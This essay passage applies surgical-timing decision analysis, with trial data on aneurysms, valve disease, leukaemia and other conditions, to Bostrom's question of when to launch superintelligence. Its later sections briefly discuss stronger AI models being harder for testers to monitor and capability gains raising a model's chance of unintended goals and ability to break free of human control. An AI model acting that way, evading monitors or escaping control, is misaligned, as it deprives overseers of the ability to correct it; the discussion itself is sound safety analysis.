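The death rate of 2.5% is an average over a whole remaining lifetime, and most people's present risk is lower. Each year 62 million people die out of a population of about eight billion, a rate of under 0.8%. The derivation of p* still works if the death rate changes over time, as long as m0 is the rate at the moment of decision. A lower current rate means a lower threshold, so assuming a constant 2.5% makes the calculated wait too short for the average person and too long for people who are old or very ill.

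Events during the wait might also change the death rate. Bostrom thinks AI that falls just short of superintelligence could make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people to build biological weapons, which would be a reason to launch sooner. A treatment for ageing would instead favour a later launch. If everyone became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% in five years, a 50-year wait would carry about the same risk of death as 9.5 years do now (five years at the full rate plus 45 at a tenth of it).

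Bostrom's figure for m1 excludes any danger from superintelligence that arises after a successful launch, perhaps from a second, less careful system. A continuing 1% yearly risk of catastrophe would raise m1 from 0.0007 to 0.0107. Success would then be worth less, which would lower the threshold from 19% to 11% and lengthen the wait in the base case from 9.4 years to about 14.

Bostrom expects the same considerations to apply to a gradual launch as to a single one. If developers could release a system in small steps and undo the ones that went wrong, they should begin with the safe steps earlier than t*. They would get some of the benefits sooner, and they would learn things from small failures that they might not learn from research alone. If the steps can't be undone, or if each one makes the next harder to refuse, they have to decide before the first step, and spreading out the launch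 gives no reason to start early.

Uncertainty about the starting risk has no effect if nobody can learn more, because E(t) is linear in p0 and only the average matters. Suppose that the risk today is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average is 50%, and the best fixed date is still 9.4 years away, with 910 expected years of life. If a test could reveal the true risk today, people would launch at once if it were 10%, for 1,260 expected years, and wait 15 years if it were 90%, for 796. The average is 1,028, so the test would add almost 120 expected years of life per person. Because information can move the best date a long way in either direction, any fixed date is second best if useful tests are coming.

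Uncertainty about the speed of progress changes the best time to operate, even when nobody can learn more about it. Suppose the risk is equally likely to fall by 20% a year or not to fall at all. The best fixed wait is then about 5.5 years, shorter than the 7.3 years for a certain fall of 20% a year, because there is an even chance that people will die waiting for an improvement that never comes.

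Steady progress is perhaps the least realistic assumption, since it means research cuts the risk by the same percentage every year for ever. Part of the risk may be impossible to remove. If the risk could never fall below 10%, and only the risk above that shrank by 10% a year, the best wait in the base case would be 8.3 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be 27%. Once progress slows because researchers have solved the easier problems, it would also favour an earlier launch than a constant rate does.

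Progress that comes in jumps can mislead anyone who looks only one year ahead. Suppose that the heart patient's operation kills 30% of patients and is not improving, but a new technique that kills only 5% will arrive in a year. Waiting a month gains her nothing. Waiting the full year gives her about 16.5 expected years of life, compared with 14 if she has the operation now. The rule of weighing the next year's progress against the next year's deaths works only when the gains arrive smoothly and shrink over time. Otherwise, she has to calculate her expected years for each possible date and choose the date with the most.

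## Estimating the death rate during the wait

The best waiting time depends heavily on the background death rate, so someone who overestimates that rate will act too early, and someone who underestimates it will wait too long.

Doctors have often misjudged the death rate, and it took randomised trials to correct their estimates. Yet it should be the easiest of the four quantities to measure, because people are already dying of the condition and somebody usually counts them.

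### Turning survival records into a yearly rate

Severe aortic stenosis is a good example of how the estimate works. The valve through which blood leaves the heart stiffens and narrows. No drug can stop this, so the only cure is a new valve. Many patients feel well at diagnosis, and doctors traditionally advised them to wait until symptoms appeared.

*Early Aortic Valve Replacement of Asymptomatic Severe Aortic Stenosis*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, cites a cohort of 861 patients who had severe aortic stenosis but no symptoms. Of these patients, 93% were alive after two years, 86% after four and 75% after eight. If S is the fraction alive after t years, the formula m = −ln(S)/t gives yearly death rates of 3.6%, 3.8% and 3.6%. These rates barely differ, so a constant rate describes the cohort well.

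Some of those deaths have causes other than the valve. Each year, 2 or 3% of people in their early seventies with healthy valves die, and a new valve doesn't change that risk. The argument for operating now depends on the difference between m0 and m1, which may be only about one percentage point.

The same paper includes a second cohort of 622 patients. After five years, only 25% of them were alive and had not had a valve replaced. The formula then gives 28% a year, but this is not a death rate, because it also counts people who had a valve replaced, most of whom survive the operation.

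Confusing a dangerous event with a death causes the same kind of error. A brain arteriovenous malformation is a tangle of abnormal blood vessels that can bleed. *Treatment of Brain AVMs (TOBAS)*, the protocol for a trial of treatments, puts the risk of a first bleed at about 1 to 4% a year and the chance of dying from it at 10 to 30%, perhaps less on recent data. Multiplying the two gives a yearly death rate from bleeding of between 0.1 and 1.2%. A patient who hears only about the 4% could easily think that waiting is several times deadlier than it is. (Bleeds also disable people, which the formula can include by giving those years a lower quality.)

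Comparing treated with untreated patients can mislead even more. An abdominal aortic aneurysm is a bulge in the body's largest artery, and it usually kills if it bursts. In the 1960s, the surgeon Emerick Szilagyi found that 49% of patients with large aneurysms were alive five years after surgery, compared with 17% of those under observation, according to *A primer on infrarenal abdominal aortic aneurysms*. The formula gives death rates of 14% and 35% a year, so waiting seems to add 21 percentage points to the yearly rate.

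Surgeons tend to turn down the frailest patients, who would die sooner than other patients even without an aneurysm. Among patients whom Szilagyi considered unfit for surgery, ruptures caused 42% of deaths and heart attacks caused 31%, so even a perfect operation would have prevented fewer than half of those deaths.

Counting ruptures directly gives a much lower figure. The primer cites a pooled analysis of 1,514 unfit patients, in which the rupture rate was 3.5% a year for aneurysms 5.5 to 6 centimetres wide and 6.3% for those wider than 7 centimetres. Surgeons attempted emergency repair in only 54 of the 171 patients with ruptures, and 58% of those patients died. If everyone who went without repair also died, about 87% of ruptures were fatal. The aneurysm would then add about 3 percentage points to the yearly death rate for patients in the narrower size range and 5.5 for those in the wider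 one.

Doctors can adjust a group's death rate for an individual using measurements that predict death. Desai, Gondi and colleagues (2026) report in *A Contemporary Approach to the Management of Asymptomatic Severe Aortic Stenosis* that, in a registry of 1,763 patients with aortic stenosis, those whose blood passed through the valve at five metres per second or faster had about six times the cardiovascular death rate of the rest. This multiplier applies only to the cardiovascular part of m0, not to deaths from other causes such as cancer.

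### Trials of treating now against waiting

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to be treated or to wait, so the two groups start out equally frail. The trials below compare immediate treatment with watchful waiting, in which doctors monitor patients and treat them if a specified sign appears. They therefore measure the danger of waiting with monitoring and treatment available, which is usually much lower than the danger of never being treated.

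Four of the trials concern small aneurysms, roughly four to 5.5 centimetres wide. The UK Small Aneurysm Trial and the American ADAM trial compared open surgery with regular ultrasound scans. CAESAR and PIVOTAL used a gentler method, in which the surgeon lines the artery with a fabric tube inserted through the groin. Three others, RECOVERY, EARLY TAVR and EVOLVED, concern aortic stenosis without symptoms. The table gives deaths from any cause.

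| Trial | Patients | Follow-up | Died after immediate treatment | Died after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Small Aneurysm Trial | 1,090 | 12 years | 64% | 67% |
| ADAM | 1,136 | 4.9 years | 25% | 22% |
| CAESAR | 360 | up to 4.5 years | 14.5% | 10% |
| PIVOTAL | 728 | 1.7 years | 4% | 4% |
| RECOVERY | 145 | 12 years | 15% | 32% |
| EARLY TAVR | 901 | 3.8 years | 8% | 9% |
| EVOLVED | 224 | 3.5 years | 14% | 13% |

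None of the four trials of small aneurysms found a statistically significant difference in deaths between waiting and treating immediately. In ADAM, 2.7% of patients in the immediate group died from the operation, while aneurysms in the waiting group ruptured at a rate of 0.6% a year. At that rate, it takes more than four years for the number of ruptures to equal the number of deaths from the operation.

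Most people who waited still had the operation eventually (62% in ADAM and about three-quarters in the UK trial). Waiting mainly postponed the risk of surgery, though people whose aneurysms stayed small or who died of something else first avoided it altogether.

A short trial counts all the deaths caused by surgery but only some of those caused by waiting, because surgery causes deaths in the first month and waiting causes them over many years. In the UK trial, patients in the surgery group were more likely to die at first, but after 12 years slightly fewer of them had died than in the waiting group. PIVOTAL followed patients for less than two years and recorded 15 deaths in each group, too few to rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

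Waiting can also make the remedy more dangerous. In CAESAR, about one in six patients who waited could expect to become ineligible for the gentler repair within three years because their aneurysm had changed shape. The usual formula assumes that p only falls, but for these patients it would have risen.

Patients did clearly better with waiting than with treatment in ARUBA, a trial on brain malformations that had not bled. According to *Crucial trials in neurosurgery*, doctors at 39 sites in nine countries enrolled 226 patients; half received medical care alone, and half also had an attempt to remove or close off the malformation. The organisers stopped the trial early. After an average of 33 months, 10.1% of patients on medical care alone had died or had a stroke, compared with 30.7% of the treatment group. *Untangling the Modern Treatment Paradigm for Unruptured Brain Arteriovenous Malformations*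 gives the five-year figures as 13.6% and 35.3%.

These percentages combine deaths with nonfatal strokes, so they do not give m0. They also depend on who treated the patients and how. Only 19% of the treatment group had microsurgery, although it is the first choice for the less risky malformations. A better method would have a lower p, just as inoculation did when a skilled inoculator performed it.

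ARUBA is also a weaker guide for young patients. In the waiting group, deaths and strokes occurred at about 3% a year over five years. At that rate, the group would take about 15 years to reach the treatment group's 35%, even if treatment prevented every later stroke. That gives a 70-year-old good reason to wait, but a 25-year-old may live with the risk for another 50 years, and five years of data can't show whether waiting is better over that long a period.

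In aortic stenosis, one of the three comparisons of deaths favoured early intervention, and the other two showed no clear difference. The favourable result came from RECOVERY, in which Korean doctors randomised 145 patients with very severe narrowing. *Aortic Valve Interventions in Asymptomatic Severe Aortic Stenosis* reports that after four years, 1% of the early group had died from surgery or cardiovascular disease, compared with 15% of those who waited. After 12 years, the figures were 3% and 24%. Deaths from all causes work out at roughly 1.4% a year with early surgery and 3.2% with waiting.

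EARLY TAVR tested a valve that doctors insert through an artery, without open-heart surgery. Of the patients who had the valve at once, 26.8% died, had a stroke or went into hospital unexpectedly for a heart problem, compared with 45.3% of those who waited. Almost all the difference came from hospital admissions, and deaths were nearly equal. A patient might well choose to have the valve early to avoid a stay in hospital, but the trial gives very little reason to hurry when calculating expected years of life.

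Waiting was also brief in EARLY TAVR, where about 87% of the waiting group received a valve during the trial, after a median of 11.1 months. The median in RECOVERY was 700 days, according to *Aortic Valve Replacement for Asymptomatic Severe Aortic Stenosis*. EARLY TAVR therefore mostly compared replacing the valve immediately with replacing it about a year later, and waiting a year does little harm when the death rate is low.

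EVOLVED enrolled only patients with scarring of the heart muscle, on the theory that they had the most to lose by waiting. It found no significant difference in deaths or in its main measure, which combined deaths with unplanned admissions for the valve disease. Adamu, Makgoro and colleagues (2026) caution in *Early aortic valve intervention versus clinical surveillance* that some patients in the early group had their operations late, which may have hidden a benefit.

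Differences in severity probably explain much of the disagreement. In RECOVERY, blood passed through the valve at an average of about five metres per second, the speed at which the registry found a sixfold death rate. The average was about 4.4 in EARLY TAVR and EVOLVED. But severity probably does not explain all of the disagreement, because a fourth trial, AVATAR, found fewer deaths with early surgery among 157 patients whose average was about 4.5.

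Some patients in RECOVERY may also have had symptoms without knowing it. People with a narrowed valve often become less active gradually, so they never get breathless enough to notice. RECOVERY gave exercise tests only to patients whose symptoms were unclear. Most untreated patients die within two or three years of their first symptoms, a rate of around 40% a year. If 5% of patients had hidden symptoms and died at that rate, they would add two percentage points to the group's death rate in the first year.

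Pooling the studies does not settle whether early treatment saves lives. Adamu and colleagues combined four randomised trials with four observational studies and found 41% lower odds of death with early treatment, but the benefit was not consistent across the randomised trials. *Early Aortic Valve Replacement of Asymptomatic Severe Aortic Stenosis* pooled only randomised trials and found fewer deaths overall, but no clear difference in deaths from heart disease. The overall result should be treated with some caution, because a new valve should save lives mainly by preventing deaths from heart disease.

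Good monitoring can also make the wait safer. Desai and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which doctors tested patients' hearts during exercise every year and operated on those who did badly. Patients put off surgery by an average of almost three years, and none died of heart disease during follow-up.

### Checking the 2.5% figure for humanity

Bostrom estimates humanity's background death rate at 2.5% a year. He subtracts the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from the UN's 2024 figure for life expectancy at birth, about 73 years. He rounds the difference to 40 years, and 1/40 is 2.5%.

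Each year, 62 million people die. In a population that the UN put at 8.2 billion in 2024, that is a death rate of about 0.75%, less than a third of Bostrom's rate.

Both figures can be right, because the 2.5% is a lifetime average and deaths cluster in old age. A decision about the next 10 or 20 years should be based on the death rate for those years. At a constant 2.5% a year, about 1.7 billion of the people now alive would die during the base-case wait of 9.4 years, whereas at the actual rate the number is closer to 600 million.

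The formula for the acting threshold makes it easy to see what this does to the wait. With m0 at 0.0075 and everything else as in the base case,

p* = (0.00750 − 0.00071)/(0.00750 + 0.10536) = 0.060

t* = (1/0.10536) × ln(0.500/0.060) = 20 years.

Twenty years is too long, however, because the people now alive will get older. The world's death rate stays low partly because births add young people, but Bostrom's model includes only those alive at the start, so that group's death rate rises every year.

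A rough correction is to start the rate at 0.75% and let it grow by 3% a year. People then have 45 years left on average, close to the 43 that Bostrom's subtraction gives before rounding. The best date is still when the falling risk meets the threshold, but the threshold now rises as people age.

| Background death rate | Best wait | Risk at launch | Share who die during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
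| 2.5%, constant | 9.4 years | 19% | 21% |
| 0.75%, growing by 3% a year | about 16 years | 10% | 14% |
| 0.75%, constant | 20 years | 6% | 14% |

A more realistic death rate therefore lengthens the base-case wait by six or seven years and roughly halves the risk people should accept at launch. The true wait may be a little over 16 years, because the death rate of a young population rises slowly at first and faster later.

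The mistake reduces expected years of life only slightly, because the curve is flat near its peak. With the rising death rate, launching after 9.4 years gives about 1,060 expected years of life, 4% less than the 1,104 from launching after 16. But launching that early also almost doubles the chance of killing everyone.

Current death rates leave out disasters that have not happened yet. In the online discussion of his paper, Bostrom pointed out that a large nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a breakdown of order could be devastating for people now alive, even if humanity later recovered. If such a disaster had a 1% chance each year and would kill half of everyone, it would add 0.5 percentage points to the annual death rate, which would shorten the 16-year wait to about 13 years.

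Bostrom accepted in the same reply that the argument for speed depends on this danger. He wrote that if people could somehow become safe, individually and collectively, the interests of those now alive would favour a much slower and more cautious approach.

### Lowering the death rate while waiting

A third option, besides acting now or accepting the condition's death rate while waiting, is to lower that rate with an interim treatment. Doctors call this treatment a bridge because it keeps the patient alive until a better one is available.

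If the heart patient's operation kills 60% of patients today, her best wait without a bridge is 1.9 years, and she can expect to live 8.5 years in all. A bridge device that halved the extra danger from her diseased arteries, from 15% a year to 7.5%, would lower her background death rate from 20% to 12.5%. Her best wait would then lengthen to 5.8 years and her life expectancy would rise to 10.7 years.

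Fitting the device as a bridge might also kill her. In this example, the bridge is worth having if that risk is below about 20%. If the operation killed only 30% of patients, she should have it now, so she would not need a bridge.

Mechanical heart pumps are the best-known bridges. In the REMATCH trial of 2001, American surgeons randomised 129 patients with severe heart failure to a pump or to drugs alone. After one year, 52% of those with pumps were alive, compared with 25% of those on drugs. By the reciprocal rule, these figures imply average survival of about 18 months and nine months, so the pump halved the death rate. The patients were too ill or too old for a transplant, so the pump was their last treatment rather than a bridge, but the trial still measured the pump's effect on m0.

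In one trial, surgeons gave a temporary artificial heart to 81 patients who were close to death, and 79% lived long enough to have a transplant. In a comparison group of 35 similar patients without the device, 46% did. The trial did not randomise patients, so it is weaker evidence than REMATCH, but the difference is large.

Humanity's equivalent of a heart pump would be a treatment for ageing that did not require superintelligence. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would deliver one quickly, because new medicines need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world. He thinks that if global mortality changes sharply when superintelligence becomes possible, it is more likely to rise than fall.

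He calculates the effect of both changes in a more detailed model, in which safety improves quickly once a system is ready to launch and then more slowly. The model discounts later years by 3% a year unless stated otherwise. The table shows the best pause if a system were ready today and its risk fell at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on.

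| Starting risk | Death rate doubles to 5% | Death rate stays at 2.5% | Death rate falls to 0.07% | Falls to 0.07%, with a 1.5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 2.6 years | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |
| 95% | 5.0 years | 6.3 years | 24.7 years | 41.2 years |

The figures 1.3 and 6.3 appear so often because safety progress slows at those points, making them natural times to stop waiting. A change in the death rate does not affect the pause unless it is large enough to make the next, slower stage worthwhile.

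Bostrom says that the fall in mortality lengthens the pauses, "but not dramatically so". That description fits his scenarios with 20 years of safety work before the system is ready, where the longest pause is about three years, but in the scenario shown in the table, the pause for a starting risk of 80% nearly triples.

The discount rate also limits how much a lower death rate lengthens the pauses. In the model, people lose by waiting both because they may die and because they value later years less, so the loss depends on the sum of the two rates. With a 3% discount rate, cutting the death rate from 2.5% to 0.07% reduces the sum only from 5.5% to 3.1%. With a 1.5% discount rate, the sum after the cut is 1.6%, and the pauses become much longer. Bostrom notes that even if nobody died any more, it could still be best to launch eventually, since life afterwards might be much better and people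 would rather have that sooner.

One commenter objected that these tables leave out the most important number, the probability that a treatment for ageing will arrive without superintelligence. Bostrom tries eight scenarios for safety progress and several discount rates, but he treats a fall in mortality as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. In the discussion, he said that progress in longevity medicine had been slow and that an expensive treatment would be hard to get to most of the world, but he gave no probability.

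The simple model shows roughly how much that probability matters. Suppose a treatment might arrive in five years and cut the death rate by 90%, from 2.5% to 0.25%. If people have to fix a launch date today, a 10% chance of the treatment lengthens the base-case wait only from 9.4 years to 10.2. A 50% chance lengthens it to about 15 years, and certainty lengthens it to 32. The objection is therefore strong only if the treatment is likely.

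If people can change the date later, they may not need the probability yet. In the base case, the risk will still be 30% in five years, which is too high for a launch with or without the treatment, so they should wait until then. By that time they will know whether the treatment works. If the starting risk were below about 15%, launching at once would be best even if the treatment were certain to arrive. The probability affects today's decision only when the starting risk is between about 15% and 19%.

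## Estimating how fast the method becomes safer

Doctors estimate the background death rate from past deaths, but the rate of safety progress, r, concerns future operations. Past records are therefore a guide to r only if whatever made the operation safer will continue during the wait.

An operation can become safer because researchers find a better technique, because the patient's own condition becomes easier to operate on, or because surgeons improve with practice. If each of these multiplies the risk of acting by its own factor, the rates add up:

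r = progress in technique + change in the patient + gain from practice.

Any of these terms can be negative. A patient who waits gains from a better technique and from a condition that gets easier to treat, but she gains from the surgeons' practice only if other people have the operation in the meantime. Every patient would rather go after the others, but if all of them wait, the surgeons get no practice and the operation stays just as dangerous.

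### Leukaemia before and after imatinib

Chronic myeloid leukaemia is a blood cancer that used to be fatal. It begins with a slow phase that can last for years and ends in a fast one called blast crisis. Before 2001, the only known cure was a transplant of blood-forming stem cells from a donor, which itself killed many patients. *An approach to the management of chronic myeloid leukemia in British Columbia* reports that even among patients whose donor was a relative, 29% died from the transplant within seven years.

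Imatinib, a pill that blocks the protein behind the cancer, then became available. This leukaemia had once been the most common reason for a transplant, but by 2020 it accounted for fewer than 200 of the more than 10,000 donor transplants reported to one large registry, according to *Questions concerning tyrosine kinase-inhibitor therapy and transplants*. Most patients take imatinib for life, so it lowers the background death rate rather than making the transplant safer. But for someone deciding whether to have a transplant now or wait, it was the safer treatment.

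*Long-term outcome of patients with newly diagnosed chronic myeloid leukemia* (Gratwohl, Pfirrmann and colleagues, 2016) reports a German-led trial that ran while imatinib was being introduced. The trial followed 427 patients who were fit for a transplant and joined between 1997 and 2004. The 166 with a matching family donor were to have a transplant within a year. The other 261 started on the best available drugs, at first mainly interferon. Of those in the drug group who never had a transplant, 84% eventually took imatinib or one of its successors.

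In the first four and a half years, 22% of the transplant group died, compared with 12% of the drug group. This comparison makes the drugs look better than they were, because about half of the drug group were no longer counted by then, having had a transplant from an unrelated donor. Adjusted for those patients, estimated survival was equal in the two groups at four and a half years. After ten years it was 76% with a transplant and 69% with drugs, a difference that could be due to chance.

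So even with a far better drug on its way, the patients who started on drugs did not clearly live longer. Their survival depended a lot on how long they could safely wait. In the drug group, 41% of patients whose leukaemia was high-risk at diagnosis were alive after ten years, compared with 73% of the others.

Delay also made a later transplant more dangerous. *Recommendations of the Canadian Consensus Group* warned that survival was significantly lower if doctors delayed the transplant by more than a year, and that patients who had reached blast crisis seldom benefited from one. For these patients, r was the sum of the effects of improving techniques and their own worsening condition.

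Another hoped-for improvement did not happen. Early results had suggested that patients might do better if doctors gave them back their own stem cells, which avoids the attack that a donor's cells can make on the body. But the 44 patients assigned to this treatment in the German trial did no better than patients on drugs. Someone who had turned down a donor transplant in 1997 to wait for this treatment would have faced the risks of waiting without any benefit.

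Nobody in 1997 knew which of the two would work, so the right input was the chance that a better method would arrive. Suppose the heart patient's operation kills 30% of patients, and a technique that kills only 5% has a chance h of arriving in any year. The risk then falls by an average of 25h percentage points a year, so r is 0.25h/0.30, or 0.83h. By the formula for the acting threshold, she should wait only if h is above 0.36, which means she expects the new technique to take less than about 2.8 years on average to arrive.

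### Waiting for dead tissue to separate

In necrotising pancreatitis, inflammation kills part of the pancreas or the tissue around it. Surgeons used to remove the dead tissue early if the patient's organs were failing. *The Role of Open Necrosectomy in the Current Management* describes the only randomised trial of when to operate. In that trial, 56% of patients died when surgeons operated within three days of the first symptoms, compared with 27% when they waited at least 12 days. The organisers stopped the trial because early surgery was killing so many patients.

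Surgery becomes safer here because the patient's condition changes, not because surgeons become twice as good in 12 days. Leppäniemi, Tolonen and colleagues (2019) explain in *2019 WSES guidelines for the management of severe acute pancreatitis* that the dead tissue gradually separates from the living tissue, so surgeons can remove it with less bleeding and damage. The guidelines advise putting off surgery for more than four weeks where possible.

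A larger set of records gives a rough value for r. *A Conservative and Minimally Invasive Approach to Necrotizing Pancreatitis Improves Outcome* (van Santvoort, Bakker and colleagues, 2011) reports on 639 patients followed at 21 Dutch hospitals, of whom 242 had surgery or another intervention. The death rate was 56% if the intervention came in the first two weeks after admission, 26% in the next two weeks and 15% after that. The fall from 56% to 26% in about two weeks works out to roughly 5% a day.

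The formula for the best wait works as well in days as in years. Suppose, for illustration, that the disease kills 1% of waiting patients a day. The acting threshold is then about 16%, and the operation's risk would fall to that level about a month after admission, close to the guidelines' four weeks. If the risk fell only half as fast, the best date would move by only about three days, but the patient would have to accept a risk of 27%.

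The risk of intervening probably did fall more slowly than 5% a day, because doctors operate early on the patients who are too ill to wait. In the Dutch records, 78% of the 32 people who had early emergency surgery died, making up about 25 of the 65 deaths after an intervention. *Early versus delayed interventions for necrotizing pancreatitis* pooled 11 studies and found the odds of death 70% higher with early treatment, but the patients treated early also tended to have failing organs. Anyone who had an intervention in the fifth week had also already survived the first four. The randomised trial avoids both problems.

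The gain from waiting also doesn't continue indefinitely. Leppäniemi and colleagues say nobody knows how long surgeons can delay before new complications, such as a blocked bowel, outweigh the benefit.

A value of r for one method may also be wrong for another. Dutch doctors later tested the same kind of delay with a gentler treatment, a tube that drains the infected tissue. Van Veldhuisen, Sissingh and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Outcome of Immediate Versus Postponed Intervention*, report that about 20% of patients died whether they had the tube at once or later, though with only about 50 patients in each group, the trial could have missed a large difference. Patients who waited did need fewer procedures, typically one instead of four, and 17 of the 49 avoided the operation because they got through the first six months on antibiotics alone.

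### The infants who went first

Some infants are born with the two main arteries of the heart attached the wrong way round, which is fatal without surgery. In the arterial switch operation, surgeons cut both arteries, swap them, and move the tiny vessels that supply the heart itself. They began doing this in the late 1970s.

*Early and Late Outcomes after Arterial Switch Operation* cites one hospital where the death rate among infants was as high as 60% at first and later fell to 4%. Surgeons usually operate in the first few weeks of life, so the early patients could not have waited ten years for a more practised surgeon. Children born later got most of the benefit from the higher risk these patients took.

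Practice doesn't always make an operation safer. *Analysis of a cluster of surgical failures* (de Leval, Francois and colleagues, 1994) examined 104 arterial switches by a single surgeon, de Leval himself. Only one of the first 52 infants died, but seven of the next 16 did. If his true death rate had still been 5%, the chance of so many deaths in 16 operations would have been about six in a million. He went to another hospital and learned to copy every detail of the methods of a surgeon who lost very few patients. One of his next 36 patients died.

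His retraining shows that surgeons can pass on what they learn, so new surgeons need not learn the same lessons by harming patients. Mussa (2016), in *Mentoring new surgeons*, found five early deaths in 449 arterial switches by four surgeons, and none in the operations that new surgeons did under an experienced colleague. But the first patients had to be operated on before any surgeon had experience to pass on.

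Each additional year of practice also lowers the risk by less. Suppose a surgeon does 50 operations a year and each doubling of the total cuts the risk by 30%. Going from 50 operations to 100 takes one year, but going from 400 to 800 takes eight, so the yearly fall in risk shrinks from 30% to about 4%.

### Turning a mortality series into a rate

If the risk was p1 in one year and p2 in a later year, T years apart, then

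r = ln(p1/p2)/T.

With more than two points, one can plot the logarithm of the risk against time and fit a straight line, whose slope is −r.

Great Ormond Street, the London children's hospital where de Leval worked, has records for 606 arterial switches over 30 years. Newswise's *very low 30 day mortality can give false sense of complacency* (2014) lists deaths in the first 30 days and between 30 and 90 days. The right-hand column below is the sum of the two, and the values of r are calculated from the first and last decades.

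| Period | Died within 30 days | Died within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1983–1992 | 23% | 26% |
| 1993–2002 | 6% | 9% |
| 2003–2012 | 1% | 3% |
| r over the 20 years between midpoints | 0.157 | 0.108 |
| Yearly fall in the risk | 14.5% | 10.2% |

Hospitals traditionally report deaths within 30 days, which makes progress look faster than it was. Better intensive care kept very ill infants alive for longer, and some of them died in the second or third month. In the last decade, three infants died in the first 30 days and six in the next 60 days. Extending both trends for another 20 years would give a predicted risk of 0.04% from the 30-day figures and 0.35% from the 90-day figures.

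Both predictions also rest on very few deaths. Three deaths in about 300 operations could reflect a true risk anywhere from 0.2% to 3%. De Leval and colleagues suggest also counting near misses, such as having to put an infant back on the heart-lung machine after trying to take it off. Near misses are more common than deaths, and they started to rise sooner. Counting them would have raised the first alert at the surgeon's 49th patient, instead of the 59th with deaths alone.

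A hospital's death rate can also fall because its patients are easier to treat. *Outcomes of the arterial switch for transposition during infancy* covers 749 infants at one hospital. The 16% with complex defects had about 11 times the odds of dying within 90 days as the others. If 2% of ordinary patients die, and the share of complex cases halves from 16% to 8% over ten years because the hospital sends more of them elsewhere, its death rate would drop from 4.7% to 3.4%. That would appear as an r of 0.034, although no infant was any safer. Calculating r separately for each kind of patient avoids this error.

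Hindsight also distorts estimates of r, because surgeons gave up on most of the operations that didn't work, so those with 30 years of records are mostly the ones that did. A patient who expects a new operation to become safer as fast as today's standard ones did is leaving out treatments such as the failed leukaemia transplants. The arrival of imatinib doesn't show that earlier transplant patients chose badly, just as Jenner's vaccine doesn't show that earlier patients were wrong to choose inoculation.

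Extending a trend too far underestimates the risk, because some of the remaining risk comes from defects that are hard for any surgeon to repair.

### Safety progress in AI

Because no superintelligence has been launched, researchers have to estimate r for it from work on weaker systems. Gan (2026) writes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe, so Gan's economic model has to take its figure from forecasters' judgements.

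Gan mentions evidence on both sides. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in 2026 that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. A group of leading AI researchers warned in 2024 that safety research was lagging behind the danger. Both claims can be right, since research can speed up and still fall further behind, but neither provides a value for r.

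Tests on existing models could provide one, as near misses do for surgery. Suppose testers find half as many dangerous actions in this year's model as in last year's. If they catch the same share each year, the true number has also halved, even if they don't know what that share is. But stronger models may be harder to monitor. If the share that testers catch fell from 80% to 30%, the true number of dangerous actions would have risen by a third, even though testers found half as many. This is a worse version of the mistake with 30-day deaths, because the missing failures might never be discovered.

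How fast the method becomes safer also depends heavily on whether alignment training, which teaches a model to pursue the goals its developers intend, carries over to new situations and later models. If it does, each year's work adds to the last. In Gan's model, safety knowledge accumulates and continues to protect later, stronger models, and the results depend heavily on how well that knowledge transfers.

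Suppose instead that researchers halve the risk every year, but each year's new model undoes a quarter of the accumulated halvings. The total then levels off at four halvings, and the risk never falls below a sixteenth of what it would be without the research. To find out which of these cases is closer to the truth, researchers have to test a model in situations unlike those it was trained on. A good score on familiar tests is weak evidence that r will stay high.

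Estimating the best wait doesn't always require a precise value of r. The best wait is 9.4 years in the base case, and it stays between seven and ten years if the risk falls by anywhere from 5% to 20% a year, although the risk at launch varies much more.

It matters more whether the risk is falling by more than 2.3% a year, because below that rate waiting doesn't increase expected years of life. People who wait 9.4 years for progress that never comes would have 562 expected years of life, compared with 700 if they had launched at once. People who launch at once when the risk would have fallen by 10% a year lose 210 expected years. On these numbers, it is worse to be too pessimistic about research than too optimistic, and people who are waiting can change their plans if they notice that progress has stalled.

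### When waiting makes the launch more dangerous

For AI, r may be negative. Gan notes that gains in capability raise both the chance that a model has unintended goals and its ability to break free of human control. Waiting while developers make the system more capable is like delaying surgery on a patient whose condition is getting worse. If research alone would cut the risk by 10% a year and growing capability alone would raise it by 20%, then r is 0.105 − 0.182, or −0.077, and the risk rises by 8% a year.

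With this r and a background death rate of 2.5%, the formula gives an acting threshold of −47%, which is meaningless. The formula applies only when the risk starts high and falls to the threshold, but here the risk rises. The reasoning behind it still works. During each year of waiting, people die of the existing condition and the launch becomes more dangerous. As long as the risk keeps rising, people should act now if that is better than never acting, and otherwise they should never act.

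In Bostrom's first case, where the break-even risk is 97%, people facing a 50% risk that only gets worse should therefore launch immediately. This alarming recommendation depends on further assumptions, including that today's weaker system would bring the same benefits as a later one. If it couldn't cure ageing, people would gain much less by launching it early.

The risk may also rise before it falls. Suppose it rises from 50% to 60% over the next two years, and research then cuts it by 10% a year. The best launch date is about 13 years away, which gives 832 expected years of life, compared with 700 for launching at once. Someone who looked only at the first year would estimate a negative r and launch far too early. As with progress that comes in jumps, the only reliable way to choose a date is to compare the expected years of life for every possible one.

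Unlike heart disease, which gets worse whatever the patient decides, a system becomes more capable only if developers keep working on it. If they stopped for the length of the wait, and research kept cutting the risk by 10% a year, r would be 0.105 and the best wait would again be 9.4 years, worth 910 expected years. A negative r is therefore a reason to stop building stronger systems while the safety work catches up, and a reason to launch at once only if nobody can stop the building.

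## Letting new evidence decide when to act

A date calculated today depends on current estimates, many of which will be outdated by the time it arrives. Someone who plans to act in nine years will learn in the meantime how fast the method is improving, and perhaps how dangerous it is. They can use that knowledge if they follow a rule of the form "act when you observe this" instead of fixing a date. Doctors who monitor an aneurysm already follow such a rule when they wait to operate until it reaches a certain width, however many years that takes.

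A small example shows how much a rule can add. Suppose a patient's liver disease has a mild stage and a severe one. In each year of the mild stage, she has a 10% chance of moving to the severe stage and a 2% chance of dying. In the severe stage, she has a 30% chance of dying each year and never improves. A transplant in the mild stage gives her 12 more years on average, and one in the severe stage gives her 10.

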